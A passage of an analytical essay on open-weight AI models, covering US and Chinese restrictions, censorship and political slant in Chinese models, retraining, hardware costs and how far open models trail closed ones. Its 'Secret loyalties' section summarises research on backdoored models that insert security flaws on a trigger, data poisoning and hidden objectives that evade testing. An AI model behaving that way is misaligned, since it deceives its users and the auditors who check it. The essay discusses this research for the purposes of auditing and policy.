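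American officials have considered restricting Chinese models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July revived the idea, according to *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026).

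Supporters of restrictions worry about hidden backdoors, weak safeguards and Chinese political influence. An essay in Just Security proposes that the government and American developers write standards to test for these problems, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Testing for backdoors should be fairly uncontroversial, but the tests would also measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". That is understandable given what Chinese law requires of chatbots, but a government that grades models on ideology could use the same test to steer them.

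Sacks and another former White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, objected that a ban would hurt innovation and hand the market to the leading American companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights on 24 July, and Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban. The same day, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not done so over their models by 15 October, and describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models instead.

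A ban on Chinese models would raise awkward legal questions. The Entity List mainly limits what others may supply to a listed company, so it isn't an obvious way to stop an American from downloading a free file. Another essay in Just Security mentions a proposal to declare a national emergency, which would let the president restrict commercial dealings involving Chinese models. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or one improved by an American start-up and hosted by someone in Europe.

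Limits on releasing open models might also be unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they also treat these limits as a prior restraint, a restriction on publishing something before it appears, which American courts usually oppose. Export law might still let the government stop an American company from publishing a frontier model. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls.

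### China's draft export controls

China makes many of the open models that people in other countries rely on, and on 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of models that pass certain thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists these as 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) or a place among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four had reached the size threshold.

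The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and to keep AI under human control. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft therefore wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded, and it might not stop new releases. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explained on 20 November that the government had not settled exactly which technologies and activities the rules would cover.

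In its October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the American think tank CNAS (2026) described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. Thorbecke takes a calmer view in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the supply but isn't doing so.

Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' hacking abilities before release. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. People who had built on earlier Qwen models, as Rio's government had, could keep those models but couldn't download the full successor.

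### Other points of control

A government can restrict open models before anyone trains them by limiting access to chips. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* ("SI" is the outlet's term for AI) puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department said it was bringing remote access into line with its existing controls on shipping chips, while China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

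The US curbs on overseas computing could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The article also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. The curbs might therefore limit Americans' future choice of open models more than a ban on downloading them would, without making it illegal for anyone to use one.

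After a model is released, a government can pressure intermediaries. Hosting sites can delete the model, though other people will have copies. Cloud providers are more important, because the largest open models need far more hardware than most people own. American officials drafted an order that would have made US companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. A provider facing that risk might drop the models even if the government never banned them. App stores matter for people who use AI mainly on their phones. Apple and Google can remove an assistant that a government objects to, and few users know how to install one any other way.

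Governments can also punish people for using banned models. They would struggle to find a model running offline on a private laptop, but they could deter most people from using one, and businesses would obey because they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. A ban would therefore work best against hospitals, newspapers and universities, and worst against criminals, who already break the law. That is a serious objection to banning models on security grounds. It also means that a government that didn't mind criminals having such models could still keep the models out of most of public life.

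### What this means for the argument

These events support the claim in premise 2 that governments can compel the companies that control assistants, at least over access. They also bear on premise 3, that people find steering hard to escape when only a few parties control the assistants. Competition let people who lost Fable 5 switch to another company's model. But within two weeks the same government was also deciding who could use OpenAI's newest model, so competition under a single government offers only limited escape, in the United States as well as in China.

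Premise 4 has only limited support. A downloaded model provides the insurance that Ball describes, but only for what its owner already has. Newer models depend on a few companies that the US and Chinese governments can both influence, and an owner who never gets a better model will fall behind people who do.

These events give little support to premise 5, because a court overturned one designation and the government itself lifted the June order, and neither required anyone to own an AI. The events also don't settle whether assistants will mediate much of what people read and decide, or whether distributing powerful models is worth the risks, such as cyberattacks, which both governments gave as a reason for their restrictions.

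## Whether a downloaded model still carries its maker's slant

A government can't switch off a model running on someone's own computer, but it may have influenced the model before anyone downloaded it. A downloaded copy doesn't include the host's hidden instructions or live filters, but it keeps whatever slant the maker's data and post-training put into the weights, including anything a regulator required.

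In DeepSeek's own app for R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, filters on the company's servers monitor conversations and interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive subjects, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A downloaded copy doesn't include those filters, but DeepSeek also post-trained the model under China's content rules, and the copy still avoids many of the same subjects.

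*InfoOps Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a model's slant comes from its maker's servers and how much from the model itself. It tested 19 models with prompts based on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with these prompts 64 percentage points less often than with harmless ones. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 prompts, which can explain at most 28 points of the gap. Much of the rest probably came from the model itself and would remain in a downloaded copy.

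Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country, changing only the cities and the name of the government. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. Earlier research found that China's social media censors similarly tolerate some criticism but remove posts that could bring crowds together.

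Liu's team couldn't separate the effects of a model's weights from those of its host's filters, although the gap between settings also appeared among open-weight models. Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models was much less reliable. Chinese models seemed 18.4 points more cautious about politics in particular, but the difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

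### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the censorship in R1's weights. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, dropped any that American models treated as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because they kept only censored questions, the total doesn't show how often R1 censors. They then had an AI model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

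R1 rarely refused openly. In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases, it gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. People who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but a reader who knows little about Taiwan might accept this reply as an answer. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions when they were translated into Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

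The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with. In its 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of them in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Later that year, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English speaker might therefore take longer than a Chinese speaker to notice such a model's slant.

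These percentages are far lower than those in *R1dacted*, mainly because CAISI counts the talking points a model endorses, whereas *R1dacted* classifies each whole answer as censored or not, on topics chosen for their sensitivity.

CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China. When it published its DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But independent academics have found a slant in the same direction. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese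 models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu didn't set out to test downloaded copies, so host filters may have affected some of their results.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers, which rules out interference by the host. But it reported only on the model's abilities, security and safeguards, not on censorship. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped releasing censorship results, although the administration had told it in its AI plan to test for censorship (Khanna, 2026). People who rely on a government to measure the slant of foreign models also depend on its willingness to publish the results.

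### Retraining

Anyone with enough skill and hardware can try to remove a slant from a model with open weights. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further on factual answers about the subjects it had avoided, and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it all 10,030 questions and found no censorship of the kinds they had defined.

Naseh's team also got the original R1 to answer the questions, and two OpenAI models acting as judges rated its answers more accurate than R1-1776's in about 58% and 63% of comparisons. For instance, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. So its answers can mislead even when they are uncensored, and a user who chose the model for that reason may be less inclined to check them.

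Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that retraining can bring out censored facts without covering the censored subjects. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and compared the answers with a list of more than 1,500 facts. The models' answers were often false but occasionally correct. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The training had taught it nothing about China, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

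None of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed every falsehood. They had picked questions that Qwen answered badly, so ordinary users would see fewer falsehoods than the researchers did. They also cite research that found official patterns of refusal persisting in "decensored" versions of Chinese models. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it classified them as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model did, so an owner could check a suspicious answer on the same laptop.

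Most people won't retrain a model themselves. They will download someone else's retrained version and have to trust that person's judgement about what counts as a factual answer. Retraining clearly improves answers on subjects like the Tiananmen protests, where the suppressed facts are well documented. The improvement is less clear on questions where informed people disagree, because the retrained model may only have a different slant.

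### Secret loyalties

Researchers found the censorship in R1 because they knew what to ask. A secret loyalty of the kind in Forethought's coup scenarios would be much harder to find, since whoever planted it would try to keep it from showing up in tests.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built simple examples of such hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that had made it misbehave, it became better at recognising its real trigger, so the behaviour seemed to have disappeared when it hadn't. Someone who retrained a downloaded model and then tested it could be misled in the same way.

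A saboteur might not even need to work for the maker. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had seen far more clean data. But the trigger only made the models write gibberish. A lasting loyalty to a politician would be much more complicated, and the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could produce one.

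A maker can also introduce a slant more directly, by training the model on censored answers. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so checking those scores alone would not have exposed the censorship. But the training had side effects that could give an auditor a clue. The censorship spread to other Chinese subjects, and the model began to skip its usual reasoning on some unrelated science questions.

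Hidden traits can also pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same original model, trained only on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, though nobody could have found the preference by reading the training data. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different original models.

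That limit may explain an encouraging result from the American company CTGT, reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). CTGT trained an American model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested it on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China with one about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered two man-made famines, the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. According to CTGT's own post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the new model answered like the American original. CTGT tested only one pairing of models, and it sells customised models of this general type. But its result is consistent with *R1dacted*, in which the six small models that DeepSeek itself made from R1's outputs censored at most 0.3% of the questions.

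These experiments suggest that a model doesn't automatically inherit the politics of another model whose answers it was trained on. They are less reassuring when a company builds a family of models from one original, because a hidden trait would pass more easily between them.

### What auditors gain from open weights and open data

In an audit exercise that Marks and colleagues described in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is good evidence that access matters, but the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious. Casademunt and colleagues warn that behaviour researchers have planted themselves may be unusually easy to detect.

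Open weights let an auditor test one fixed version of a model for as long as necessary, without a host that could recognise the auditor and adjust the answers. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing this activity across different models without deciding in advance what to look for. The method found a pattern linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both an R1 model and a Qwen3 model. The researchers then used 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tibet and media freedom, to measure how much this pattern influenced the answers.

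An auditor can't tell from a model's weights alone where a slant came from. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base model behind R1 on "plain web pages and e-books", but this description doesn't show which pages the company left out.

Open data lets researchers look for state influence in the training text itself. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages that match news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. The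 rest had spread across the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the matches.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so the same researchers had to infer what it contained. They gave each model the first half of phrases typical of state media and checked whether it could complete them. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included the material but doesn't show how much of it. The researchers needed open weights to test whether such material changes a model. They gave Llama 2, an American model, further training on 6,400 scripted articles, and it then answered questions about China's government more favourably than before almost 80% of the time.

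A government can also influence models whose makers it doesn't control. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language where the state controlled the media more tightly. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, so it isn't cultural steering. But they warn that governments now have a reason to do it on purpose, and a downloaded model would still carry the resulting slant.

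Open data has limits too. Nobody can read everything that went into a large model, so auditors mostly find what they think to search for. They wouldn't have thought to check lists of numbers for a preference for owls, but a model can pick up that preference by training on numbers generated by a copy of itself that has it.

### Whether many models means many outlooks

An owner who distrusts one model can consult another, but this helps only if their slants differ. Models often do differ on Chinese politics. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless prompts but only 18% of prompts critical of China, while ten of the 19 models complied with both kinds at nearly the same rate. Someone who asked DeepSeek and one of those ten about Tiananmen would quickly notice a difference.

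Models differ less on questions that no government has singled out. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as requests for creative writing or ideas, and compared different models' responses to a sample of them. Models from different companies gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

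Later work helps explain the resemblance. Waight and colleagues found traces of the same state media in several companies' models, because the companies train on much the same web pages. Models also learn from one another's output. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

A simple calculation shows why resemblance matters. Suppose that people use *n* models equally, and that each model's slant on some issue varies around neutral with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two models' slants, so that ρ = 0 means they are unrelated and ρ = 1 means they are identical. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the average slant a variance of σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/*n*). Its spread is the square root of that:

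σ√(ρ + (1−ρ)/*n*)

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71σ | 0.87σ | 0.95σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.74σ | 0.91σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.71σ | 0.90σ |

Ten unrelated models cut the spread of the average slant by about two-thirds. If the correlation between their slants is 0.8, ten models cut it by only 9%, about as much as 1.2 unrelated models would, and adding 90 more makes almost no difference. These correlations are illustrative. Jiang and colleagues measured how similar answers were, not the correlation between political slants, which probably varies a great deal from one issue to another. The formula also assumes that slants vary around neutral. If every model leaned the same way because they had all learned from the same pages, averaging would not remove that shared lean.

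Individual users still get slanted answers even if the slants cancel out across a population. For example, if half a country used an assistant that leaned 10 points to the left and the other half used one that leaned 10 points to the right, the average slant would be zero. The two halves' views might also move further apart. A variety of assistants makes it harder for one party to push the whole population in the same direction, but it protects individuals only if they compare assistants, and most people use the one they already have.

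### Fully open models and Project Tapestry

One proposed remedy is to publish everything that went into a model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does this with its OLMo models, releasing their training data, code and intermediate versions. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. A user who suspects that an answer repeats propaganda can look for its source, though a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer.

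Apertus is as open, and its records show how one model's slant could affect another. Its developers used Qwen3-32B, one of the two models in which Casademunt and colleagues found censorship, to pick out controversial questions. A model trained to present official positions as settled might overlook the controversy in some questions about China. This may not have affected Apertus, but outsiders can investigate because the developers documented the step, while few people would know to ask about a similar step in a closed model.

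Project Tapestry, which LeCun advises, tries to involve more people in making the base model. He complains of today's open-weight models, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) proposes that the institutions training the shared model keep their data private and exchange only weights.

The first trial, completed in September 2026, involved four sites in India, Australia and the United States. It showed that the method can work across separate institutions, and that training continues at one site when another drops out. But the Indian site had more computing power than its Australian partner and finished its data first, so it took in only a couple of the partner's updates. If this happened in a full-scale run, the countries with the most computing power might influence the shared model most, which is the imbalance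 Tapestry is meant to correct.

More worryingly, when models were given further training on material from a particular culture to make their outlook more local, their answers to surveys about values changed, but their behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. National versions of one base model could therefore answer a questionnaire differently and still give people much the same advice. Tapestry's partners also include Common Crawl, whose web archive is already among the largest sources of AI training data. The partnership makes sense for building a capable model, but it could make Tapestry's outlook more like that of other models.

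The AI Alliance is running a second round of tests on the gap between survey answers and behaviour. It plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the compute, data and money.

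## Whether individuals can hold enough capability

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same file, but governments and large companies have more computing power, data and staff to use it with. Critics of personal AI argue that equal access to weights therefore doesn't bring equal power.

### The same weights, unequal power

A model uses compute every time it answers, and it can usually do better with more. It can reason for longer, write several answers and keep the best, or run as thousands of copies at once. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* argues that most consumers won't experience Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 at its best, because they have the weights but not the compute.

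In Hackenburg's persuasion experiments in Britain, a model small enough to run on a laptop became more persuasive when it wrote many replies and a second model, trained on records of earlier conversations, chose the best one to send. This took extra compute, the conversation records, and people who knew how to build the second model, all of which a government or an AI company has in plenty.

Even professional developers find open models harder to use in products than closed ones. Among developers surveyed for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% use open models, but only 51% of those users get them into finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames the gap mostly on poor tools and a lack of trust, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

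The critics are right that a released model is more useful to a ministry than to a citizen. But someone steering a population has to reach millions of people, while the owner of a personal AI only has to deal with the messages that reach one person. A laptop that generates 90 tokens a second could produce almost 8 million in a day, far more than its owner could read. Extra compute matters much more when a government concentrates on a single target, such as a reporter whose sources it wants to find.

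Keeping the weights secret wouldn't remove the inequality either. The company, and any government that could compel it, would still have the model, and the public would have only the access that the company or government chose to offer.

### What fits on which machine

The memory that a model's weights need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. People who run models at home often compress them to 4 bits per parameter, which costs some accuracy. A model with 35 billion parameters then needs

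35 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 17.5 × 10⁹ bytes, or 17.5 GB.

This is the size of model that Buterin describes running on a laptop in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. The laptop's graphics chip has 24 GB of memory, and loading the model leaves about 6.5 GB for the text it is working on. The next model up, with 122 billion parameters, needs 61 GB and wouldn't run on that machine. It ran at 18 tokens a second on a laptop with 128 GB of shared memory, and Buterin finds anything below 50 too annoying to use.

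Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they would take up 1.4 TB, but the file Moonshot published is about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Holding it in memory would take twenty processors with 80 GB each. K3 consists of 896 "expert" sub-networks and uses only 16 of them for each token, which saves a great deal of calculation. But the next token may need different experts, so every parameter still has to be in memory, as Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* explains.

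Individuals who have a model's weights still need the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, and estimates of the cost vary widely. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) puts the price of 64 Nvidia B200s at 25.6 million yuan, about $3.6 million. The Japanese technology writer Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, thinks 12 to 16 older H200s would be enough, at 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly $1 million.

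| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Rough cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 13 GB | A laptop with 36 GB of memory | Several thousand dollars |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | A laptop with a 24 GB graphics chip | Several thousand dollars |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 8 H200s | $265,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 16 H200s | $530,000 |
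| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 64 B200s | $3.6 million |

The Chinese article's figure for DeepSeek allows for 8 bits per parameter, which gives better answers but doubles the memory.

Few people would buy such hardware to save money. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a commentary on the cost of running K3, gives a lower estimate of about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) for the hardware, which would draw nearly 45 kilowatts. Moonshot itself charges $15 per million output tokens. At that price, $2.4 million would buy 100,000 tokens a day for more than 4,000 years.

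A thousand people could still buy the same hardware by contributing $2,400 each, a larger version of Buterin's suggestion that friends share a computer. But they would depend on whoever ran the machine, and a government could find one large computer much more easily than a thousand laptops.

Laptops can now run fairly capable AI models. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports one programmer's tests of three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro in November. The models passed nearly every check on routine jobs such as using other software and pulling facts out of sentences. They were less reliable at precise work, and the smallest got at most three of six text-search patterns right. Letting a model reason before answering often helped, but it made the largest one worse at programming. That model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without reasoning, but when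 it reasoned first, it took 14 minutes and only five of the ten worked.

Buterin found much the same with Qwen. It wrote a working flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt, but laptop models can't be left to keep improving a piece of software on their own, the way leading closed models often can.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind, although its weights had come out only two days earlier.

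How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the best open model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a lag of 4–7 months for two older open models, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

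The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards questions they have seen. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore be too low.

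A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when models are improving fast. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was about six months behind. He remarked that the lag had shrunk but "the months are denser now". Artificial Analysis, which compares models, recently scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on its revised index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, gives these scores and an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because of American chip rules and because companies with closed models have made it harder to train rival models on their outputs.

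All of these comparisons use the best open models, which hardly anyone can run at home. In Mozilla's September data, the best open model of any size was only two or three points behind the leading closed model on that month's version of the index. The best that would fit on one server was 10 points behind, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, a good home computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable on benchmarks as the best models of late 2025.

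Governments and AI companies may be further ahead of individuals than the public frontier suggests, because it excludes models that companies keep private or, like Anthropic's Mythos 5, offer only to approved customers. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a home computer that is a year behind the public frontier is fifteen months behind that company.

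### Parity and sufficiency

Whether this gap matters depends on what personal AI is for. Individuals with laptops don't have parity, meaning AI that matches what the powerful have, and probably never will. Sufficiency means having AI that is good enough for a particular job, such as checking a claim, finding another source or reading a law, and individuals already have it for some jobs.

A citizen who wants to know whether a new law lets the police search phones without a warrant can have a laptop model summarise the law and point to the relevant section. In the MacBook tests, each version of Gemma correctly answered at least four of five questions about a long file. That is good enough only if the citizen then reads the section. Qwen once gave Buterin a figure of 312.5 km for the walk from Paris to Rome and back, which is really 2,768 km. Most people would notice that mistake but might miss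 a similar one about a fine or a deadline.

A weak model with good sources can often do better than a strong model working from memory, and sources take up little storage. Buterin keeps a folder of reference material on his laptop for the model to search, so that it has to use the internet for fewer questions. He imagines a collection of about a terabyte, which is smaller than K3's weights.

The four protections in premise 4 of the argument for personal AI need different amounts of capability. Access to rival sources requires only a model that is good enough for the task. If the dominant assistant leaves out a minister's bribe, a modest model can find the newspaper report, provided a newspaper has published one and the search engine still lists it.

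Some ways of scrutinising a dominant assistant need only a model that is good enough for the task, while others need one nearly as capable as the assistant itself. A small model can sort through thousands of the assistant's answers for signs of a slant. Finding a secret loyalty in a frontier model probably takes a model of similar ability, which a court, a university or a rival company might have but a person with a laptop wouldn't.

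A home model may be adequate for discussing politics, but people compare it with what they would give up. If an assistant steered by a government or company can do a day of someone's work and the home model can't, most people will keep the steered one open all day. They will probably ask it about the election as well, because it's already open.

Individuals could use both local and hosted models. Buterin would like a local model to handle everything first and consult a stronger hosted model only when it has to, after removing private details. This would keep political questions on the owner's computer while sending difficult programming questions to the hosted model. The hosted model's answers could still be slanted, but its host would know less about the user.

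Bargaining power needs the most capability, because customers can't put much pressure on a company by threatening to leave for something far worse. They don't have to own the hardware, though, so a model like K3 on a rented server can restrain a company's prices and behaviour. Even having the same model weights wouldn't help people much against an employer or a state that no longer needs human labour.

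How capable a personal AI needs to be can change as frontier models improve. Forgeries made with those models may become harder to recognise, while laws will be no harder to read. Personal AI is therefore more likely to be capable enough for looking things up than for countering a stronger system.

### Who pays for open models

Individuals also need someone to keep training new models for them. Tech.eu reports that the strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China, according to a Mozilla count reported in Tom's Hardware. People who want an AI that nobody else controls therefore rely on a handful of Chinese and American companies to keep giving their models away.

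The companies that release open models could stop. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, who says large American companies mostly release them for publicity and to get people using their technology. The decision often rests with a few researchers and can change within a week. Shwartz Ziv says nobody really knows why the Chinese companies release theirs.

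A company can become less open without closing all its models. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, Alibaba published good Qwen models in almost every size up to 235 billion parameters in 2025 but kept back the largest, Qwen3-Max. Releasing the smaller models helps Alibaba advertise the large one. This arrangement suits laptop owners, who couldn't have run Qwen3-Max anyway, but not the universities and newspapers that might have.

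Open models earn little for the companies that make them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models and had no obvious reason to publicise this, reports that they account for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. The revenue figure comes from OpenRouter, whose customers are developers, so it may not describe the whole market. Some makers have begun to charge the businesses that profit most. Moonshot lets most people use K3 commercially for free but imposes extra terms on large companies that offer it as a service, and the French company Mistral's licence for one of its models has a similar exception.

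Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has campaigned for more American open models, doubts that this is enough. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that open models' long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. He expects them to do well at repetitive business tasks, where price matters most. But closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, as he wrote earlier in Interconnects, and people like him continue to pay for closed models. Open models catch up on those tasks after the closed companies have earned money from them.

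Lambert also thinks closed companies could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. The maker of a downloaded model can't easily do this, because it never sees what people do with their copies. This privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model at home, but it also deprives the maker of information that would improve the next version.

### Ball's warning

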